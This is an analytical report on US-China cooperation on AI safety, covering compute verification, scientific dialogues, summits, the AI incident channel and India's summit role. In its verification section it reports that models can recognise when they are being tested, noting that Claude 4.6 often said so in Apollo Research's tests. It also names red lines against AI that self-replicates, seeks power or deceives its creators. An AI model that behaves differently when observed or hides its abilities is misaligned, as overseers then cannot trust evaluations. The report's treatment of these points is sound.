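Suppose the United States and China want to agree that nobody will use more than 10²⁶ operations (steps of arithmetic) to train a model without first making a case that it is safe. Researchers from both countries set out to design a way to check compliance. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the agreement has to set the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible and specify which types of chip count. Inspectors then have to account for all compute above that amount.

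An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If chips run at 40% of that speed during training, Huawei's site at Horinger, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, would reach the limit in about five weeks. A hidden site a tenth as large would take about a year. To rule out a violation within a year, inspectors would have to find every site with more than about 8,000 H100-equivalents, as well as smaller sites used together.

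The first of the four risks is low here, because counting operations does not improve a model. The second is also low if the check reveals only what both countries have agreed to share. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly unarmed aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A meter for AI chips could likewise report the total number of operations and nothing about the model's design.

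Protecting secrets is a bigger problem. Inspectors inside a data centre could learn about its hardware and security systems, and building a meter into a chip requires detailed knowledge of how the chip works. Huawei and Nvidia would both be reluctant to share that knowledge with a team from the other country. Engineers are working on devices that do not depend on the chip's design, which might avoid the problem.

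The last risk is that one country's engineers build a flaw into the meter that lets them make it read low. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders to look for flaws.

So rivals could reasonably share this project, at least as research. They could test the meter on a small cluster that holds no secrets, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest a shared research cluster for such trials. Installing it at Horinger or Colossus 2 would be a much bigger step, because the third and fourth risks would then involve each country's most valuable computers.

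### What can anyone check today?

Outsiders can already find large data centres and roughly estimate how many chips they hold, as Epoch AI did at Horinger. Anyone can test a model once its developer releases it, and governments can check some chip shipments.

Inspectors cannot find out what a data centre has been computing just by visiting it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that forbidden computations leave no physical trace to distinguish them from permitted ones, and the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions and to train a banned model. Researchers therefore want mechanisms in the hardware that monitor computations as they happen. One proposal goes further and would use a programmable device to block any computation the agreed rules prohibit. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues called the development of such methods "nascent", and *The 2026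 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed them as a subject for research.

Two studies of verification are fairly optimistic all the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even quite soon, if they had the political will and the monitored countries took some part. It identifies several core difficulties:

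- Better algorithms let developers build a stronger model with the same compute, so a fixed limit gets looser every year.
- Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, which makes it easier to stay below a threshold at each of them.
- A country that wants to cheat can disguise what its chips are doing.
- Very capable AI systems may bring threats that inspectors have not faced before.

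*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes up to six layers of checks, so that one layer could still catch a country that got past another. But it says governments cannot have confidence in the technical layers until researchers have built and attacked working versions. For now, an agreement would have to rely heavily on counting chips, visiting sites and ordinary intelligence work, which might be enough to catch a large, careless violation.

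Checking whether a model is safe is harder still. Engineers can prove mathematically that some small programs will behave as intended, but Bucknall and colleagues consider these methods inadequate for language models. Tests are less reliable than they used to be, because some models can detect when they are being tested. According to the 2026 Singapore report, the testing company Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6 often wrote that it was being tested, and Apollo decided that its own results were not reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. A government that wanted to prove its models safe might be unable to do so, however much access it gave its rival.

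### The precedent of nuclear testing

Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent for this kind of work. The two countries signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The scientists helped settle the dispute without showing each other how to build better bombs, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

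Seismometers in other countries can detect a nuclear explosion, so the experiment gave both governments more confidence in a measurement they could already make roughly from a distance. Training a model uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does everything else in a data centre. The nuclear limit was also easier to define, because 150 kilotons meant the same in 1990 as in 1974, while 10²⁶ operations produce a better model each year. Governments owned their few nuclear test sites, whereas most of the computers that train AI belong to companies, which also use them to handle customers' data.

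By 1988 a treaty already existed, but it had been held up for 14 years for lack of a measurement that both governments would accept. The United States and China have not agreed to any limit on AI. The precedent is good evidence that rivals can do this sort of research together, but weaker evidence that a treaty will follow.

### What scientists from both countries have agreed

American and Chinese researchers already write AI safety papers together. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner in AI safety and still was in 2022, though most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

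The best-known joint statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of track 2 meetings. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started the series in 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

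They first met near Oxford that October. Their statement, which CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces, said that AI might threaten human existence in the coming decades. It called for governments to register models above a certain level of capability, for independent audits, and for "red lines" that would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them. It also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Nineteen people signed, four of them from Chinese institutions, and none listed a frontier AI company as their employer.

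Two meetings followed in 2024. In Beijing, the scientists proposed specific red lines, including bans on AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power or deceive its creators. Their statement claimed that scientific and government coordination during the Cold War "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe", as quoted in Wasil and Durgin's *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). In Venice that September, the group turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for research into independent verification, and Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* includes a proposal that countries could limit market access to those who complied with global standards. A fourth meeting, held alongside the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2025, called again for red lines and for AI that is safe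 by design.

The latest statement came from a meeting in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists all four founders among the signatories. The statement focuses on criminals and terrorists, and warns that, probably within a year, people with very limited resources will be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage now. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), says that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. It asks governments and developers to agree on legally binding thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. For open-weight models, it recommends removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data.

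The cyber warning already looks well founded, given what Z.ai's GLM 5.3 could do to Firefox later that year. The change of subject probably also makes the London statement easier for governments to accept. Washington and Beijing have little to lose by agreeing to stop terrorists, and each can carry out most of the statement's recommendations on its own, such as protecting power grids and learning to test models for dangerous abilities. Sharing warnings about attacks and screening orders for synthetic DNA would need more coordination. The statement's priorities do not include having the two governments verify each other's conduct, which was a central subject in Venice.

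More than 100 people from 11 countries attended a conference convened by Singapore's government in April 2025 and helped to write *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). It sets out research on assessing the risks of AI, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. It also identifies "areas of mutual interest", where developers lose little by sharing, and compares such sharing to Boeing and Airbus exchanging safety information. That idea comes from the paper by Bucknall and colleagues. Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both documents, so the Consensus does not independently support the paper's conclusions.

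The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who spoke for themselves rather than their employers. The Chinese contributors came mainly from universities and research institutes. By the second conference, in May 2026, people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei had joined them. Neither list of contributors includes DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or the US government's testing centre, although the centre's British, Japanese and South Korean counterparts took part in both years.

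### Has anyone acted on the statements?

No leading developer appears to have promised to spend a third of its research budget on safety, and neither government appears to have adopted the Beijing red lines. Some policies resemble what the scientists asked for. China requires companies to register AI models, but its rules for generative AI took effect two months before the first IDAIS meeting. Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments, and many Western developers have published safety frameworks. Bucknall and colleagues trace the international push for those frameworks to commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview in the same month that the London statement recommended early access for defenders, so the statement cannot be the reason.

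There is better evidence that officials have heard the scientists. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the Beijing and Venice statements, discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials in Shanghai in 2025. It also reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned at the conference about losing control of AI that improves itself. Officials may have changed their minds in such conversations without saying so, which makes the influence of track 2 talks hard to measure. The statements do show that prominent scientists in both countries can agree on a fairly detailed list of dangers.

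### Safety in parallel

In July 2026 Sheehan proposed an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel", which requires little trust. Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. The two would also exchange warnings about new threats and ways of dealing with them, using official talks for sensitive matters and track 2 talks for the rest. Binding agreements would be welcome, but the approach does not depend on them.

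An earlier Cold War example fits this approach better than the Joint Verification Experiment. Bucknall and colleagues write that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent people from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war, so the United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons. It did not have to verify anything, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

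Sheehan thinks the talks would also help each government judge how well the other understands a danger. The Americans need not believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk very seriously, but a detailed conversation often makes it obvious whether people have thought hard about a problem and built defences against it. The talks would not prove that either side will use its defences, but would be more useful than guessing.

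Deciding what to share is the hardest part. Sheehan thinks some of the most valuable exchanges would be about how to test models for dangerous new abilities, such as designing pathogens or escaping human control. These tests are a form of evaluation, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on. Sheehan recognises the danger and suggests discussing general approaches to testing if the technical details are too sensitive. He would probably want even an adversary to have a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

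That trade assumes that people would use the safer model in the same way. The risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe could more than cancel out a gain of that size, and nobody can yet measure safety precisely enough to calculate such a ratio. Techniques that only reveal a problem seem a safer place to start, since they are more likely to delay a release than to speed one up. One example is a way to tell when a model is behaving well because it has recognised a test.

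Others who have studied the talks also favour small steps. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), a report in a Chinese state newspaper on an October event at the Brookings Institution in Washington, quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who suggested "selective sharing". He said the two governments could begin with limited information about worrying incidents, even ones already in the news, and add more later. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, did not think arms control was a suitable model yet. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He preferred to discuss standards and guidelines, which Bucknall and colleagues rate as the safest subject. Washington and Beijing had by then agreed to hold regular talks and set up the AI incident channel.

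Parallel work suits precautions that benefit a country even if its rival does nothing, such as repairing hospital software or finding out whether a model is hiding its abilities. It would not work for a long slowdown, which neither country is likely to attempt alone. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. If they then needed a binding limit, they would also need ways to check that both were complying, which researchers can't develop in a few weeks.

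## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI?

Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold regular talks on AI, to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, and to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither has accepted any limit on the AI it may develop. Most of these agreements consist of a few sentences in separate American and Chinese statements, and the two versions often differ.

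### Talks under Biden

President Biden and Xi Jinping started the official talks on 15 November 2023, when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco. Newspapers had suggested that they might pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear forces, but neither government announced one. The White House said the leaders wanted government talks to address the risks of advanced AI. The Chinese account listed talks on AI as one of several areas of cooperation and did not single out the risks.

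The first round of talks took six months to arrange and was held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who has since joined Anthropic, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese one. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance. The two sides issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration never held a second round.

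At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, which makes it the firmest commitment they have made on AI. They probably gave up little by agreeing. The United States had already declared in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop", and there was no sign that China planned to let a computer decide.

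The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. Suppose an AI system that analyses radar and satellite data issues a missile warning, and a president has ten minutes to respond. A human would still make the decision, but might have no time to check whether the warning was right. The statement doesn't rule this out, and it gives neither country a way to check what software the other uses in its warning systems.

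### From a quiet year to the Beijing summit

The two governments do not appear to have held any official talks on AI in 2025, when a trade war dominated the relationship. Donald Trump, who had returned to office that January, met Xi in South Korea in late October. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the resulting deal lists Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chip companies. The Chinese account of the meeting names AI as a promising field for cooperation, along with telecom fraud and infectious diseases.

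AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) notes that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written a memo accusing Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal frontier AI from American companies. Even so, Bessent said the two governments had agreed to open a direct dialogue on AI safety, but he gave no details, according to *For Trump in China, a tonal shift yields few results* (2026).

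The leaders also adopted a new description of the relationship. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May says the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credits the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, argues that Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. If so, China had reason to welcome talks on AI whether or not it expected them to make AI safer.

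### AI talks beside trade talks

The first known round of the new talks took place during trade negotiations in New York on 20 September 2026, when the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentions AI in only one sentence outside its headline, saying that the teams discussed it. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that Bessent called the meeting "very successful". He also said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

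According to Roytburg, China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, which is true only if the Geneva talks are excluded.

National security officials and diplomats led the American side in Geneva. In 2026 officials who also negotiate tariffs took over, and Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. The new negotiators are more senior and can take a proposal straight to their presidents, which may be why the incident channel came together so quickly. But a quarrel over rare earths could now delay talks about AI accidents, or one government could demand a trade concession in return for cooperating on safety.

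### The Washington summit of September 2026

Trump did not want the summit to produce new rules. On 22 September, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Two days later, in his post about leaving AI as it was, he added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" He seems to have meant that the Department of Justice could prosecute people who misused AI. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that he expected no steps towards AI guardrails at the summit.

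Trump's claim that China agreed with him is doubtful, given China's published account of the talks, which *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes at length. According to that account, Xi told Trump that the right approach was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", and that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI. Trump, it reports, said that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. Xi may still have accepted that the summit would set no new rules, since the account does not mention him asking for any.

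The White House published the results in a fact sheet late on 25 September, and China's Foreign Ministry issued a one-page statement. Together they contain three commitments related to AI safety:

- The two governments will hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November.
- They will set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.
- Their armed forces will sign a memorandum on crisis communications and crisis prevention. This appears in the Chinese statement, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports, and does not deal specifically with AI.

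Kratsios set a limit on the dialogue almost immediately, writing that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The administration was willing to discuss AI directly with China but did not want the talks to lead to global rules.

Experts were divided on how much the summit had achieved. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts could make stability more durable than friendship between the two presidents would. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but their belief in AI's competitive value made it "very difficult to take aggressive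 action together". Both views fit the September statements, which deal only with communication and would not slow either country down.

### Two names for one dialogue

The two governments use different names for the dialogue they agreed to hold. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House claimed both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's Foreign Ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

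Two months later China still wasn't using the American term itself, though its officials were apparently willing to translate it. In the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Trump calls for cooperation on "super intelligence" (超级智能), while Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence" (人工智能).

The US administration uses "SI" for all AI, which will do little harm while the two sides are only talking but could cause trouble in a written agreement. Washington could read a duty to report "serious SI incidents" as applying to hundreds of existing systems, while Beijing, taking the term in its usual sense, could say that it applied to none of them.

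### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

Bessent described his expectations for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. The two countries were still establishing it, according to *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026). Its purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Testing before release was the most ambitious item, because it could prevent accidents rather than just report them. China's public summary of the September agreement had not mentioned such testing.

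Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. Trump's tone on AI rules had changed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails. He said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reports that he told Fox News both leaders supported safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules.

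The official texts provide little support for calling this an agreement. In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention guardrails. It says the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could later include AI. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026) publicised the Fox interview, but neither government appears to have published a list of guardrails. "Minimum guardrails" is therefore best understood as Trump's description of a conversation. It is still a notable change from September, when he said he wanted no guardrails.

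### Humans and military decisions

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. If China confirmed this, the agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But Bessent's descriptions of it varied. According to AsiaOne, he first said humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

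The difference matters for weapons already in service. Some warships carry guns that can fire at an incoming missile without a sailor's order. The first version seems to forbid that, but the others would not, because defending one ship would not usually count as a major operation. The other versions would also allow a commander to approve an offensive and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets.

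Both countries could probably accept the narrower versions without changing anything. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not always require a person to approve each shot. In UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2022, China suggested treating a weapon as unacceptable if it met several conditions, including being lethal, being impossible to stop once started, and running without human control throughout its task, a combination few armed forces want.

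The official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention military AI. Xi's remark about keeping AI under human control could cover it, but he has said much the same about AI in general. China may have agreed in private, or Bessent may have read too much into the remark. Both governments published the commitment they made in Lima. Until China publishes this one too, other countries have no reason to think it has accepted a new limit on its armed forces.

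Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also met in Shenzhen and pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their declaration contained no new arms control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### Trump's statement at APEC

On the day he met Xi, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, though he accepted that the technology had harmful aspects that needed careful management. He was objecting to rules set by international bodies. This is consistent with his support for guardrails, because neither a deal he negotiated with Xi nor an American law would require him to accept such rules. When asked about working with Democrats on AI regulation, he said he would not veto reasonable safeguards, though he objected to measures that he thought would destroy trillions of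 dollars in value.

Xi wants global rules as well as talks with Washington, and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July he called for shared governance rules and technical standards. The two leaders therefore agree that they should talk to each other about AI safety, but not on whether other countries should have a say in the result.

### Did the November talks take place?

As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue round due in November took place. No date was public on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as planned for that month.

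The officials may have met without saying so, or the governments may count the Shenzhen meeting itself. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) had said beforehand that participants in the new dialogue would share testing methods and create the alert channel in Shenzhen. But nothing in the Chinese account suggests that the two presidents discussed how to test models. If no specialists met in November, the governments missed the only deadline they had set on AI.

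Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Most of the known agenda is trade. The two governments still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide the future of a trade truce that expires in January. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any outcome on AI in Miami is more likely to come from the two presidents than from the G20. They could usefully announce a date for the dialogue or publish the details of the incident channel.

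### What would the incident channel have to specify?

Bessent has described the AI incident channel as a direct way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. Berkowitz notes that some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". Officials have to know in advance what should trigger a warning, who will answer it and what both governments will do next, which is harder than setting up the equipment.

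The United States and the Soviet Union settled much of this for nuclear accidents in a 1971 agreement only a few pages long. The table compares that agreement with what the public knows about the AI channel.

| Question | Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers a warning? | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could lead to war | A "serious" incident, with no public definition |
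| Who answers? | The leaders' hotline for urgent messages; from 1988, also centres with staff on duty day and night | Not public |
| What follows? | The country that owns the weapon must try to make it harmless, and either country can ask for more information | Not public |

A trigger for notification is harder to define for AI than for nuclear weapons. If the American government had forwarded all of the 100 or more notices that OpenAI sent out about its agents in 2026, Chinese officials might soon have stopped reading them. The original American proposal covered only incidents that affect national security. That would exclude most of these notices, but it might also exclude the break-in at Hugging Face, which Chinese officials would surely have wanted to know about.

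Bessent's wording also fits closed models better than open-weight ones. OpenAI can see what its agents have been doing on its own servers. But if a criminal in a third country downloads GLM 5.3, a Chinese model made by Z.ai, and uses it to attack an American hospital, the United States would notice first, and neither Z.ai nor the Chinese government would necessarily know about it. A useful channel would therefore have to let each side ask questions and request help, as well as disclose its own incidents.

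Who answers a call about an AI incident depends partly on who learns of the incident first, which will usually be a company. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to a state office, while China's internet regulator requires companies to report major cyber incidents within hours. An American official might therefore learn about an American company's accident from a Chinese caller. Both sides' negotiators come from economic policy, and neither the US Treasury nor He Lifeng's office is an obvious place to handle an overnight cyberattack.

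Washington and Beijing may find it hardest to agree on what happens after a warning. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no common criteria for sending a warning and no shared understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A warning alone might not prevent this, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack could also call it an accident.

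The country sending the warning would need to show good faith, for example by shutting down the model and sharing technical details that help the other country block it. In return, the receiver could promise to wait for a set time before retaliating. The technical details might reveal weaknesses in the sender's systems, and waiting would be dangerous if the warning were a lie. Because of these risks, the two countries have good reason to agree on the procedure before an accident happens.

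Abiri points out that even a well-designed channel begins to work only after something has gone wrong. He suggests the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's plan to compare tests before release would be a start.

### How have earlier crisis lines performed?

The two countries already have crisis hotlines, but these have worked poorly when relations are bad. The leaders set one up in 1998. In April 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and the American ambassador struggled for hours to get Chinese officials to answer his calls. The two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, complained that the hotlines had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the United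 States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused.

China has also suspended military contacts to show displeasure. In August 2022 it cancelled several regular talks between the armed forces because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The two countries restored them only at the Woodside summit, 15 months later. American officials tend to think that a crisis line matters most when relations are at their worst, while Chinese officials have often treated it as a benefit of good relations. Some Chinese experts compare crisis lines to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver to speed. They fear that American ships and aircraft would operate closer to China if a telephone call could always limit the damage, which is a form of the risk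 compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe.

Unanswered calls attract more attention than successful ones, so the record may be somewhat better than it looks. In October 2020 and January 2021 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not about to attack, and China answered both times. In September 2024 China warned the United States before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific. But Washington had time to prepare in these cases, and none of them followed a collision or a shooting. An AI accident would be more like the Hainan collision, since officials would have little time and might not know who was to blame.

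The American and Russian nuclear centres offer a better model than an emergency telephone line. Their staff exchange routine messages in agreed formats, such as notices of missile launches, so both countries use the link even when there is no crisis. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it said it would keep sending launch notices under an older agreement. Technical staff could form a similar habit by using the AI incident channel every week for small matters, such as newly discovered software flaws or accidents that companies had already made public. China might still cut off the channel in a dispute over Taiwan, but it would then lose warnings that its own network defenders had come to rely on.

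## What has India tried to do as co-host and host of the AI summits?

India has used the AI summits to press for wider access to AI, especially in developing countries, and for a larger say in how the world governs it. It co-chaired the Paris summit with France in February 2025 and hosted the next one in New Delhi a year later. China signed the Paris declaration, but the United States refused. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which requires very little of them.

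### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain started the series in November 2023 with a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited China despite objections from members of his own party, including his predecessor Liz Truss. He argued that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. But on the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies on testing models before release.

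The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. A written statement to the UK Parliament lists two other results of the summit: a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, and Britain's AI Safety Institute, the first in the world.

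The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, already showed signs of a split. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign its statement, in which 27 countries, including India, and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks. Companies were less divided, and sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish safety frameworks.

### Why did France choose India?

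French and Indian official texts explain the choice of India as co-chair mainly by a shared view of what AI is for. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) told the Paris audience that France had wanted to chair the summit with India because he and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, both believed deeply in AI that serves humanity.

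The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three aims for the summit: wider access to safe and independent AI, less environmental damage, and global governance that is "both effective and inclusive". A joint statement by India and France of 12 February (Embassy of India, Paris, 2025) refers to a "philosophical convergence" between the two countries on AI. The statement covers subjects ranging from submarines to student visas but does not mention the United States or China.

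Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a working group that they co-chaired for India and France. The group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, and met for seven months to find points of agreement on how to govern AI.

Macron came closest to mentioning the US-China rivalry in January 2025, when he said the summit would allow "a dialogue with all the powers". The Deccan Herald reports that he named the United States and China, and added that India and the Gulf states had a role to play. At the summit he said France and India could work with American and Chinese companies "whatever the geopolitics will be". So he wanted both rivals there, but he did not say he had chosen India to keep them from dividing AI between them.

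CEPA, an American think tank, interpreted France and India's co-chairing as the start of an alliance that would form a third pole of AI power, to compete with and counterbalance the United States and China. ORF (2025), an Indian think tank, thought a broader partnership between France and India could be "a third way" through the uncertainties of the US-China rivalry.

Macron uses the phrase "third way", which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces to the tradition of Charles de Gaulle, who wanted France to be independent of both Cold War blocs. For AI, Macron mostly means avoiding dependence. Entrepreneur reports that he wanted to work with both the United States and China but to "depend on no one". In Paris he announced €109 billion of investment in French AI and urged European companies to buy European.

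In his speeches, Macron talks much more often about a third pole that competes with the two rivals for customers, engineers and influence than about a bridge that helps them reach an agreement.

French suspicion of American motives may also explain why the summit moved away from frontier risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a French government commission on AI saw an American order, officially justified on safety grounds, as an attempt to slow down foreign developers and spy on them. The order made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models. Chinese officials make much the same complaint about export controls.

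### Modi and Vance in Paris

Modi opened the main session on 11 February with an example of how training data can bias AI. He said that an app asked to draw someone writing with their left hand will probably draw a right-handed person, because most of the pictures it learned from show people writing with their right.

Modi wanted countries to set standards together, but said that governance was "not just about managing risks and rivalries". According to the text from India's Prime Minister's Office, it also meant giving everyone access to AI, particularly the Global South (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America), which was short of computing power, talent, data and money. He recommended open-source systems and offered to share India's experience of building cheap digital services for 1.4 billion people, such as its payment system. In his closing remarks, he offered to host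 the next summit and called for the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich countries, to become "truly global".

US Vice President JD Vance had other priorities. In The Spectator's transcript, *Read*, he thanks Modi for co-hosting and says that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four aims: to make American AI the global standard, avoid excessive regulation, keep ideological bias out of AI, and make sure workers benefit.

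The Journal reports that Vance said the United States did not want to "go it alone", but that international rules should encourage AI rather than strangle it. He was much less open to working with China. In Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for surveillance, propaganda and military power, and promised to block them. Fox News reports that he warned other governments against working with such regimes, and that China's vice-premier Zhang Guoqing also attended the summit.

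The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening "three-way rift" over AI. American and Chinese leaders both came to Paris but grew no closer, and the clearest dispute that week was between the United States and Europe.

### Who signed in Paris, and why

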